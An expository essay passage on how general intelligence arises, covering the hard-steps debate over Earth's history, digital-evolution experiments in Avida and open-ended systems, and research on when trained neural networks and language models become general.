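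Other causes would have delayed the earliest steps. Heat may have prevented the bacteria that first released oxygen from appearing until the sea cooled below about 70°C, but in many climate models the sea was never that hot. Low oxygen explains why no human-like animal lived a billion years ago, but not why none lived 200 million years ago, when there was already enough oxygen. The question of why only one lineage went from high general ability to human-level intelligence concerns only the period when there was enough.

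Carter had already considered the oxygen argument in 2007. He reasoned that if something outside biology kept oxygen low, the period suitable for us would be much shorter and the estimate would fall back to one or two hard steps. He thought it more likely that living things caused the rise in oxygen. The rise would then be part of the chain of steps and might itself have depended on a hard step.

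Mills and colleagues agree that photosynthesis produced the oxygen. In some models, oxygen overwhelmed the gases that removed it within about 100,000 years of the start of photosynthesis. In others, this took hundreds of millions of years, while the planet's interior cooled. Unlike Carter, they argue that in either case the rise may have been only a matter of time. They concede that if it was a lucky accident, there would still be hard steps, but geological ones. They say they have not refuted the older model but have offered a testable alternative.

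### Hanson's reply

In the blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?* (updated February 2025), Hanson grants that any one of the known steps might have been waiting for the right environment. But the gaps between steps are roughly equal, and roughly as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict both facts. Without them, he argues, the match with the time left would be a remarkable coincidence.

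The equal gaps are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between the five popular candidates for hard steps average 0.84 billion years and typically differ from that average by 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Hard steps would usually produce less regular gaps. In Hanson's lock example, the scatter is at least 76% of the average, which here would be more than 0.6 billion years. With only four gaps, such regularity could be chance. But Hanson originally searched the fossil record for major changes that looked roughly equally spaced, and choosing steps that way produces roughly equal gaps whether or not the steps were hard.

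The match with the time left is harder to dismiss because nobody chose it. Mills and colleagues can reply that oxygen levels depend partly on the cooling of Earth's interior, which, like the ageing of the Sun, takes billions of years. It would not be much of a coincidence if two such processes had timescales within a factor of a few of each other. But nobody knows whether other planets gain oxygen faster or slower than Earth did, so this reply is a guess.

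Hanson's other objection relies on astronomy rather than dates. Astronomers see no sign of civilisations spreading between the stars, so he concludes that something on the path from dead matter to such a civilisation must be extremely unlikely. If it was not a series of hard steps, it might be a "try-once" step, which succeeds or fails once and for all, such as a planet forming with the right amount of water. Such steps cannot be detected from the timing of evolution. The unlikely event could also lie in our future. Mills and colleagues point out that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky for signals. That is a good explanation for the lack of radio messages, but a weaker one for the lack of visible large-scale engineering.

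### Tests of the two models

Mills and colleagues propose two kinds of research on Earth. Biologists could check whether each candidate step happened only once and, if so, whether its first success prevented others. Geologists could work out what each step required, including oxygen, temperature, acidity and nutrients, and when Earth first met those requirements. A step that came soon afterward would support the idea of windows, while a delay of a billion years would suggest that the step was hard or that researchers had missed a requirement.

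Telescopes that can analyse the air of distant planets offer a more independent test. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare on planets like Earth. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is the hard step, many planets should have air like the early Earth's, and few should have much oxygen. If no step is hard, both kinds of air should be common, with oxygen on the older planets, and signs of technology should be common on planets that are old enough.

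Most of these observations would concern microbes and plants. Even if astronomers found a thousand planets with plenty of oxygen, they would learn only that many places had met one of the conditions for large animals. To learn how often such animals evolve human-level intelligence, they would need to know how many of those planets also had signs of technology.

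## Evolution experiments run on computers

Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale with bacteria, though nobody can restart life on Earth to count how often it would lead to learning, let alone intelligence. When one of Richard Lenski's laboratory populations of *E. coli* unexpectedly began to digest citrate, Blount and colleagues revived its frozen ancestors and let them evolve again. As Ferguson and Ofria (2023) recount in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, populations restarted from early ancestors never evolved the ability, but some restarted from later ancestors did.

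Bacteria have no brains, however, and animals breed too slowly for anyone to repeat the evolution of a complex behaviour. Fossils leave few clues to how a behaviour evolved, as Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*. A population of computer programs can go through thousands of generations in one experiment. The researcher can keep every ancestor, return to exactly the same starting point and change one condition at a time. The researcher can even test each mutation before it occurs and then allow or block it, as Lenski describes in *Digital Evolution* (2003).

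### Programs that copy themselves

Most of these experiments use Avida, which *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* calls the most widely used software for research on digital evolution. Each "organism" is a short program whose genome is its list of instructions. In Lenski's best-known experiment, the first program had 50 instructions, 15 that copied the program and 35 that did nothing. Copying errors changed, added or deleted an instruction about once in every four or five copies. The world had room for 3,600 programs and each new one replaced another, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common.

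Programs need processor time to run, and they get more of it by performing certain tasks. The experimenter chooses these tasks but doesn't choose which programs survive.

### A complex skill and its stepping stones

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic operations on 32-digit binary numbers. Performing the simplest doubled a program's speed, and performing the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. The shortest program the researchers could write to do this had 19 instructions.

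Fifty populations evolved from the same ancestor for about 16,000 generations each, with different random mutations, and 23 of them evolved the logic operation EQU. The routes to EQU took from 51 to 721 steps, where a step is a generation in which an offspring differed from its parent. The parent of the first EQU program could always perform at least four of the eight simpler operations, but no single operation was present every time.

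The researchers traced one population in detail. Its first EQU program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler operations. The final step to EQU was a single mutation. The mutation just before it had knocked out one of the simplest operations and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

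They then changed the rewards and left everything else the same.

| Operations that earned processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU | Range of true rates that fits the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) | 32–61% |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) | 30–40% |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 | 0–6% |

EQU could evolve without a reward for any particular simpler operation, but it never evolved when none of them was rewarded. The EQU-only populations tried 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million where all nine operations were rewarded, so a lack of searching does not explain their failure. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler operations. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer about how complex features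 evolve, but it also means that the 46% success rate depends on the rewards they chose.

### What zero successes can rule out

A count of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that 50 runs all fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

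The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so an experimenter would need about 3 million failures in a row to lower it to one in a million.

Even if the success rate per run is no higher than the 5.8% limit, success could be likely over a planet's history. If the true rate were 5.8%, and a planet's history were equivalent to 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one success would be 99.75%. But the 50 failures are also compatible with a rate of one in a trillion, in which case all 100 runs would almost certainly fail.

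### Reflexes before learning

A program can't gain or lose the code for EQU through experience. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) used Avida to find out when programs evolve the ability to learn during their lives.

Each program started alone on a winding trail of food. It gained points for each new square of food and lost points for stepping off the trail, and a higher score made its offspring run faster. Every square contained a number that the program could evolve to read. Zero always meant "straight on" and −1 meant "off the trail". Two other numbers marked left and right turns, but the computer chose new ones for each program at birth. A program could therefore inherit a rule for going straight, but it had to learn which number meant left.

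In three of the four environments, the start of the trail followed a pattern that inherited behaviour could exploit, such as a first turn that was always to the right. In the fourth, the early turns were unpredictable. Each environment had 50 runs, and every run began with a program that could only reproduce.

| Start of the trail | Runs whose programs finished it | Finished by learning | Finished without learning |
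|---|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| First turn left, second right | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Turns predictable from the number of squares before them | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Unpredictable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning allowed programs to finish the trail in 11 (7%) of the 150 runs with a predictable start. No program in the unpredictable environment got past the first turn, even though that environment also offered choices and cues that stayed reliable for a lifetime, the conditions biologists had thought learning needs. Pontes and colleagues conclude that learning has to build on reflexes, and that reflexes evolve only if something in the environment stays the same for many generations.

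Finding no learners in 50 runs is weak support for this on its own, because the true rate could still be almost 6%. The better evidence is that no run in the unpredictable environment finished the trail by any method, while 54 of the other 150 runs did.

The order of events also supports their conclusion. Pontes and colleagues traced 21 lineages that evolved learning, and in all of them movement came first, then sensing, then reflexes and finally learning. The most useful reflex was "error recovery". A program with this reflex always turned the same way first, and if that took it off the trail, it stepped back and tried the other way. A program that learned did the same but remembered the number that had led to the wrong turn. In one lineage, a single mutation turned error recovery into learning and raised the score from 81% to 98% of the maximum. The lineage had already carried the code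 for storing the number, unused, for many generations.

This matches the narrow-first account of the earliest stage of learning, in which fixed reactions come before associations. However, it does not independently test that account in animals, because the ancestor only reproduced and could hardly have learned before it could move.

Learning was rare partly because error recovery already worked well. Learning also needs a longer program, which takes more time to run. For the same reason, a fixed rule can be better than a brain that takes more resources to run. Cutting memory from 26 numbers to two made no significant difference, so memory was not the obstacle.

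Most of the learners were also narrow. They did badly on trails that started differently from those they had evolved on, and only two runs produced learners that could handle any trail. Even these could not relearn if the two turn numbers swapped meanings. Pontes and colleagues then ran 900 populations in an environment where the numbers swapped once, late in each trail. Only 18 runs (2%) evolved some ability to relearn. But in 10 of those, programs could relearn repeatedly on any trail, although their ancestors had never met more than one swap in a lifetime. This is a small example of an ability extending beyond the problem it evolved to solve.

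None of the 200 earlier runs had produced such flexible learners, and Pontes and colleagues infer that swaps were necessary. The counts don't establish this, because only 50 of those runs used the same trails. If flexible learners evolved in 10 of every 900 runs, a set of 50 runs would produce none 57% of the time. The family histories are more convincing, because in environments without swaps, some ancestors could relearn but their descendants lost the ability.

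### How one mutation changes the odds

The chance that learning evolves from the original ancestor, 7% or 8%, is a poor guide to the chance that it evolves from one of that ancestor's descendants. Ferguson and Ofria evolved 200 populations on a simplified trail. Learning evolved in 16 of them, while 140 relied on error recovery alone. The researchers then restarted evolution about 50 times from each of many ancestors along four of the successful lineages, to see how often learning evolved from there.

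In each lineage, one step raised the chance that learning would evolve by between 36 and 64 percentage points. Of these four steps, one made the program fitter when it occurred, two had no effect on fitness, and the one that raised the chance most was harmful. Learning appeared between 8 and 91 steps later. In one lineage, the chance rose above 50%, dropped to 20% as mutations dismantled some unused code, and then jumped to 92%.

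With 50 restarts, a true probability of 50% can easily give an observed rate anywhere from 36% to 64%, so the smaller ups and downs could be noise. Ferguson and Ofria also studied only lineages that had succeeded, and mostly those that had done so in the fewest steps, so their results show that such mutations exist but not how common they are.

If animals are similar, two species with the same behaviour could have very different chances of becoming more intelligent, and no test of living animals would reveal which had the better chance. P(high generality | modest generality, C) would then be an average over lineages with these different chances. This also makes it more plausible that octopuses and vertebrates inherited a hidden advantage from their common ancestor, as Shulman and Bostrom feared.

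### Cooperation and larger networks

These Avida experiments rewarded fixed tasks, but much of an animal's environment consists of other animals. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) tested whether dealing with others can favour a larger brain. Each of the 50 individuals had a small neural network, a set of connected units that turned the results of the last round into a decision to cooperate or not. Mutations could add or remove units, up to ten for calculation and ten for memory, and every unit lowered fitness slightly.

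The individuals repeatedly played one of two games with one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 6 points each and two defectors got 2 each. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator got 1 and the defector got 7. In the snowdrift game, two cooperators got 5 each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 2 and the defector got 8, so a player whose partner defected scored more by cooperating. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations.

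Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was spreading from a low level. Larger networks could remember how a partner had behaved and cooperate selectively. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks grew stronger as these selective strategies became more common, producing an arms race. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. The arms race could also reverse once cooperation was common enough, because individuals that always cooperated then did well without the fitness penalty of a large network. Cheats could then exploit them.

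The experiment supports the social brain hypothesis only in showing that cooperation can favour larger networks even when size is penalised. The correlations used as evidence for the arms race were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.55. They also came from only ten runs per game, in which each generation closely resembled the last, so the very small P values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each network played the same game all its life, and McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of units, which cannot distinguish a network that is good at one game from one that could learn many.

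In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the ability to infer what others want, and cooperation emerged. Because they built this ability in, their result concerns how it can support cooperation and doesn't explain how it would evolve.

### Why artificial worlds stall

A program in Lenski's experiment that performed all nine operations had no tasks left to master and could improve only by copying itself more efficiently. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software, have long wanted to create open-ended evolution, which would keep producing new and more complex forms. They still don't fully agree on how to define it, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven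 AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial systems plateau in complexity.

One likely reason is that their worlds are too simple. *TerraLingua* (2026) argues that the physical or grid-like worlds of classic systems have too little structure for improvements to build on one another. Evolution can also stop at a solution that is good enough, as it did with error recovery in most of the trail-following programs.

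Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World of Chromaria*, proposed four conditions for avoiding this:

1. An individual must pass some non-trivial test before it can reproduce.
2. New kinds of individual create new ways to pass the test.
3. Individuals decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
4. Bodies and behaviour can keep growing more complex.

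Giraffes illustrate the second condition, because they could not have evolved before there were trees. Lenski's experiment had no equivalent to the appearance of trees, because its nine rewards never changed.

In Chromaria, coloured creatures set out from the centre of a flat world and get one attempt to settle on a spot that matches their own colours. Those that succeed become part of the landscape, giving later creatures new colours to match. When Soros and Stanley ran the world without one of the four conditions, evolution stagnated. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, also found problems when the matching test was very easy or very hard.

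These experiments are evidence about which conditions matter in Chromaria. Soros and Stanley leave open the harder question of whether the four conditions are enough for open-ended evolution. Life on Earth is the only undisputed example of such evolution, so a list of requirements drawn from it may include coincidences. A list of conditions for intelligence drawn from clever primates may have the same problem.

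### Worlds that invent their own problems

Wang, Lehman and colleagues at Uber AI Labs (2019) tried to avoid stagnation by letting the problems evolve too. Their algorithm, Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), started with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. It altered the ground to create new courses with gaps, stumps and rough terrain, and kept those that seemed difficult but learnable. Each course had its own walker, controlled by a neural network. The algorithm improved each walker on its own course and regularly tried it on the others, where it could replace the existing walker if it did better.

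POET produced walkers that crossed courses on which both direct training from scratch and training on gradually harder versions of the same course failed. Progress often depended on a walker that had developed on a different course, much as EQU depended on operations that had evolved for other rewards.

Wang and colleagues argued that evolving against opponents in a fixed task, such as Go, would never produce a general intelligence able to write poetry and invent mathematics. But POET itself produced many specialists, each optimised for one course, and no generalist. It could also vary only a few features of the ground. Its successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledged that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

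More recent systems use language models to widen the range of problems. OMNI-EPIC (2025), which *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) cites, creates its environments as computer code and uses a model of what people find interesting. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes environments that become harder as agents improve, with new tasks aimed at the agents' weaknesses. Using language models removes POET's dependence on a few kinds of obstacle. But language models have already learned from human writing, so these systems cannot show what evolution would produce from scratch.

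Self-improving agents can also show all the usual signs of progress without gaining a lasting capability, and *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) gives three examples. Other researchers still work with much simpler systems, such as the minimal models in *Hash Chemistry* (2026).

Simulations of culture have come closer to open-ended growth. In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025), technologies that pass a certain threshold can keep growing more complex until they reach the simulation's upper limit. This happens early and often under some settings, but late and extremely rarely under others. The result fits the idea that human culture crossed a threshold, but the model measures the complexity of technologies rather than minds.

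### From programs to animals

Pontes and colleagues argue that digital evolution is real evolution, not a simulation of it, because the programs inherit, mutate and compete. The process is real, but its setting is artificial, since researchers wrote the first program, supplied the instructions for sensing and turning, and decided what would earn processor time. Changing the rewards cut the share of populations that evolved EQU from 46% to zero, so neither figure can serve as an estimate for animals.

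Comparisons between experimental conditions apply to animals better than the rates at which abilities evolved. Stepping stones, simple reflexes that make learning less worthwhile, and mutations that matter only much later could affect animals too, because they depend on inheritance and selection and not on a particular programming language. Pontes and colleagues removed the instruction for stepping back to check whether their choice to include it mattered. Many programs still evolved to complete the trail by combining other instructions to the same effect. Evolution can also find methods that nobody planned. In one population studied by Grabowski and colleagues, programs evolved a way to count their steps, although counting was only indirectly related to the reward.

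No experiment of this kind is known to have evolved high general ability from scratch. Michigan State University's *Evolution of learning is key to better artificial intelligence*, which announced the trail experiments, described human-level intelligence as a long way off. In his dissertation, Pontes (2021) presented evolution towards general intelligence only as a possibility for future systems.

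This failure is weak evidence that general ability is hard to evolve, because the simulated worlds contained few kinds of problem and the runs were tiny. Each of Lenski's runs executed about 11 billion instructions, while Cotra estimates that the evolution of nervous systems took 10⁴¹ operations. By that crude measure, Earth's history amounts to about 10³¹ runs. General ability could therefore be almost certain to evolve on a planet even if the chance of it evolving in any one run were far too low for a laboratory to detect.

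## When trained neural networks become general

The digital organisms in Avida met only a few kinds of problem, but a programmer can give a neural network millions. During training, a program feeds the network examples and measures how wrong its outputs are. It then slightly adjusts the strength of each connection between the network's units to reduce the error.

A network can be very good at one problem without being general. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind used the same learning method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and the chess network gained no ability at Go. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention a related result from a competition for programs meant to play many video games, in which different programs did best at different games.

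Each AlphaZero network was trained on only one game, so nothing in its training required it to become general. Since 2022, researchers have trained single networks on many problems and measured how many are needed before a network stops memorizing answers and learns a method that works on new tasks.

### Memorising urns or counting balls

One task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference. A network is given a series of coloured balls, each drawn from an urn and then put back, and has to estimate the chance of each colour on the next draw.

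Suppose a network is trained on only two urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red. The network could store both proportions and use the draws to work out which urn they came from. Or it could count the colours drawn, adding one imaginary ball of each colour so that a short run of draws doesn't mislead it.

| Balls drawn | True share of red | Estimate by memorising | Estimate by counting |
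|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red and 1 blue, from a training urn | 80% | 76% | 67% |
| 12 red and 8 blue, from a new urn | 60% | 80% | 59% |

Memorising gives the better estimate for the familiar urn but fails with the new one. It allows only two possibilities, an urn with 80% red balls or one with 20%, and 12 red and 8 blue balls are 256 times as likely to come from the first. It therefore estimates about 80% red, while counting gives (12 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 59%.

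Training on two urns favours memorising them, because they take little storage. Ten thousand urns take far more, and storing them brings little benefit because together they cover nearly every possible mixture. Counting is equally simple however many urns there are. Researchers call this use of counting in-context learning, because the network learns from the examples in its input without further changes to its connections. A network that counts is general only in a modest sense, since it can deal with any urn but nothing else.

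### How many tasks it takes

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made new tasks from images of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random formula and shuffled the labels, so a 3 might be labelled 7 in one task and 1 in another. They used a transformer, a network that can compare each item in its input with the others and the type used in today's language models. They gave it a series of labelled images, and it had to label the next one.

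The network's behaviour depended on task diversity, the number and variety of tasks in its training. With few tasks, the network memorised them and did as well on the first image as on later ones. With more tasks, it improved as it saw more examples, but only on tasks from its training. With at least 8,192 tasks, it could learn new ones. After 99 examples of clothing pictures, a network trained only on digits labelled the next picture correctly 62% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On small colour photographs, it was correct only 19% of the time.

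A network's ability to handle new tasks also depended on its kind of memory. A simpler network that processed one image at a time could store more tasks as it grew, but it never learned to handle new ones. Among networks that processed a whole series, the amount of information they could hold about the current task predicted success better than the number of connections did.

Learning a narrow skill first sometimes helped networks learn the general method. When all the tasks were equally common, the network made almost no progress for about 35,000 training steps and then improved abruptly. When Kirsch and colleagues used the same labelling in a fixed fraction of the examples, the delay disappeared, because the network memorised this easy part first and then learned the general method. The easier logic operations similarly helped EQU to evolve.

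In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a type of problem for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each problem was a hidden formula that multiplied each of eight inputs by a fixed weight, summed the results and added random noise. The network received up to 16 examples and had to predict the next output. The researchers compared its predictions with those of a perfect memoriser, which can use only the training formulas, and ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is the best choice for new formulas of this kind.

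With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memoriser. With more, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. The clearest sign of a threshold came when Raventós and colleagues trained it for longer on the same tasks. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, extra training made it more like the memoriser. With more than about 33,000, it became more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower error on the training tasks. Too little training on each task does not explain this, because in the standard run with 32,768 tasks the network was trained on each one about 3,900 times.

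The threshold depends on the size of the network and the complexity of the formula. In a smaller network, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It also roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights in the formula, from 8 to 16 to 32. The range of possible formulas grows much faster, exponentially with the number of weights. A network can therefore become general over a huge space of problems after training on a tiny sample of them, provided that one method solves them all.

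### General ability that fades

In these experiments, a network could lose its general method if it trained for long enough on too few tasks. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that this could happen even when the general method already solved the training task. Their network saw eight labelled characters from various alphabets and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label of a matching character among the eight or memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters.

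To find out which it was doing, the researchers tested it with new labels that it could learn only from the examples in front of it. Its accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while its training error kept shrinking. Earlier researchers had used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

Training on more characters slowed the loss of the general ability but did not prevent it, and deeper networks did no better. A penalty on strong connections preserved the ability throughout training, but the network then memorised little or nothing. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, which clearly have the general ability and also memorise. They suggest that the huge variety of language, with its many rare words, may postpone the loss.

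The digital organisms of Pontes and colleagues also lost the ability to relearn when their environment no longer required it. An animal lineage could do the same if a narrower solution worked slightly better on the problems it faced.

Wurgaft and colleagues found both the threshold and the fading in three different settings, and explained them by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In a simplified version of their account, memorising reduces the error by d on each example but needs k units of extra complexity. After N examples, the network prefers to memorise if

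N × d > k

If d is 0.01 and k is 1,000, memorising replaces the general method after 100,000 examples. If ten times as many tasks raise k to 10,000 and lower d to 0.001, the switch happens after 10 million examples, 100 times as many. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the delay did grow faster than the number of tasks. Their full formula, which has three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions they had not used to set those numbers.

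### One threshold to appear and another to last

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far, and it separates how a general method appears from how it persists. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ten symbols. In each task, a fixed table gave the probability of each symbol based only on the one before it. The network could either memorise the tables or estimate the probabilities from the current sequence.

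The network memorised the tables when trained on fewer than about 94 of them and learned the general method when trained on more. Between about 94 and 7,000 tables, however, it would eventually switch from the general method to memorising. Above 7,000 or so, it should stay general indefinitely, because it can no longer store and retrieve the tables reliably.

The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, since nobody has observed a network staying general forever. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the general method lasted with different numbers of tables (K) and found that the time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)². At 6,300 tables, the general method would therefore last about 25 times as long as at 3,500.

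| Experiment | Tasks needed for a general method to appear | Tasks needed for it to survive long training |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues, scrambled images | At least 8,192 | Not measured |
| Raventós and colleagues, eight-weight formulas | More than about 64, gradually | 16,384–32,768 |
| Gibson and colleagues, symbol sequences | About 94 | About 7,000, by extrapolation |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the general method and memorising develop. Both start to form early, and whichever predicts better at first receives more of the later adjustments. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the growth of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network a label for the table in use, which made memorising faster, the threshold rose about tenfold.

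At the threshold, whether the network became general depended on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 copies of it on 94 tables, each starting with different random connections. Some quickly became general, while others still had not after 50,000 steps. Someone who saw only one run, as biologists see only life on Earth, could not have told whether success was typical.

The two methods can also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network that first learned from its examples and later relied on memorised labels. Both methods used much the same second layer, and the switch came from a change in the first layer. The general method could not form quickly unless the memorising method was slowly developing too. The general method persisted when the researchers made the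 character to be labelled an exact copy of one of the examples, which removed the long-term advantage of memorising.

Neither narrow skill nor general ability consistently came first in these experiments. The networks that Kirsch and colleagues trained memorised a little before they generalised. Those in Gibson and colleagues' experiment began with a crude general rule, predicting each symbol from how often it had appeared, and only then memorised the tables or found the better method. These two methods share some parts, which looks more like the joint-growth account.

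Other work suggests that the change from memorising to generalising does not depend on one set-up. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured diversity by something other than the number of tasks and found a similar transition. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found the transition when the training tasks had more structure than purely random ones. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces it in a mathematical model, where errors on new tasks rise during training if there are few tasks and fall steadily if there are many. Most of these studies use small networks and artificial problems, and nobody knows how to count the "tasks" in a large collection of human writing.

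### Whether mathematics improves anything else

Language models offer a more direct test of whether the benefits of narrow training can spread. Developers often give them extra training in mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models trained this way and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects.

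They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated worked solutions from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
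| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics by a similar amount, but imitation made it much worse at following instructions and answering questions in conversation. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, though only slightly for following instructions. It also changed the network's internal activity less, which may be why it harmed other abilities less.

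Some of these gains probably have little to do with reasoning. A model that goes from 11% to over 65% on planning after either kind of mathematics training may mainly have learned to give its answers in the required form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, then tested it on ordinary school problems, for which the original model already presented its answers properly. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 83% to 88%, a real but small gain within a single subject, while imitation left it at about 82%.

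Transfer also works better in some directions than in others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four raised its mathematics score by about 20 percentage points, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles. The better explanation is that the model had already learned a good deal of mathematics from its original training text, and almost any practice at solving problems brought it out. If training had instead strengthened one shared reasoning ability, all the scores should have risen more evenly.

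When a model learns from a teacher model's feedback on one subject and improves at another, the improvement may come from the teacher rather than from skill spreading between subjects. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models answered programming or science questions and learned from a teacher model's corrections. They also improved at mathematics without practising it, apparently because the teacher was good at mathematics.

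### General factors across models

Researchers have also looked for general ability in language models by treating each model as an individual and each benchmark as one test in a battery. The resulting factors are far stronger than those in animals. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 in two earlier studies, three to four times the average correlation in animals.

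In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He lists several possible explanations that do not require a shared mental mechanism. Later models are better at almost everything, and developers train their models on much of the same text and aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks. A psychologist who tested children aged 2 to 12 together would find an enormous general factor because the older children would do better on every test.

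Krakauer tentatively suggests that the factor has since weakened. The share of variance it explained on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began to build models specialised in reasoning. But the later group contained only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

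*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, along with some correlations between particular tests that the factor did not explain. For example, models that did well on a test of common sense tended to do slightly worse than the factor predicted on a test of resisting popular misconceptions. As with animals, such a factor does not measure how general any one model is.

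### Games without instructions

Testing a model on problems unlike those in its training is a better way to measure generality. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. A model's score means little without the testing conditions, because training on similar games can raise it, and so can software that tracks what the model has already tried.

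### Generality inherited from people

Even a perfect score would not make a language model an independent origin of general ability, because these models learn from text written by people, who were already highly general. In evolutionary terms, this is closer to inheritance than to convergence, so language models don't belong on the list of lineages that includes apes and crows.

Despite the objection, language models are good evidence that a fairly simple method can produce broad abilities from examples of human thinking, though they cannot show what would happen without those examples. A text records people's conclusions and some of their reasoning, but it doesn't contain a working brain, so training still has to find connections that can produce sensible answers to new questions.

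The small experiments on formulas and symbol sequences avoid this problem because their networks never saw human writing, but their general methods covered only one family of problems. Agents trained in simulated worlds provide better evidence. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional environment in which a program generates new landscapes and multiplayer games. The agents learned by reinforcement, without human demonstrations, and each generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The final agents made at least some progress on all but a few of the new tasks in the test set, and people could not do those few either.

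AlphaZero also learned without human examples, but it trained on a single game at a time and stayed narrow. The contrast with XLand suggests that training on more varied tasks led to more general abilities, though the two systems also differed in many other ways.

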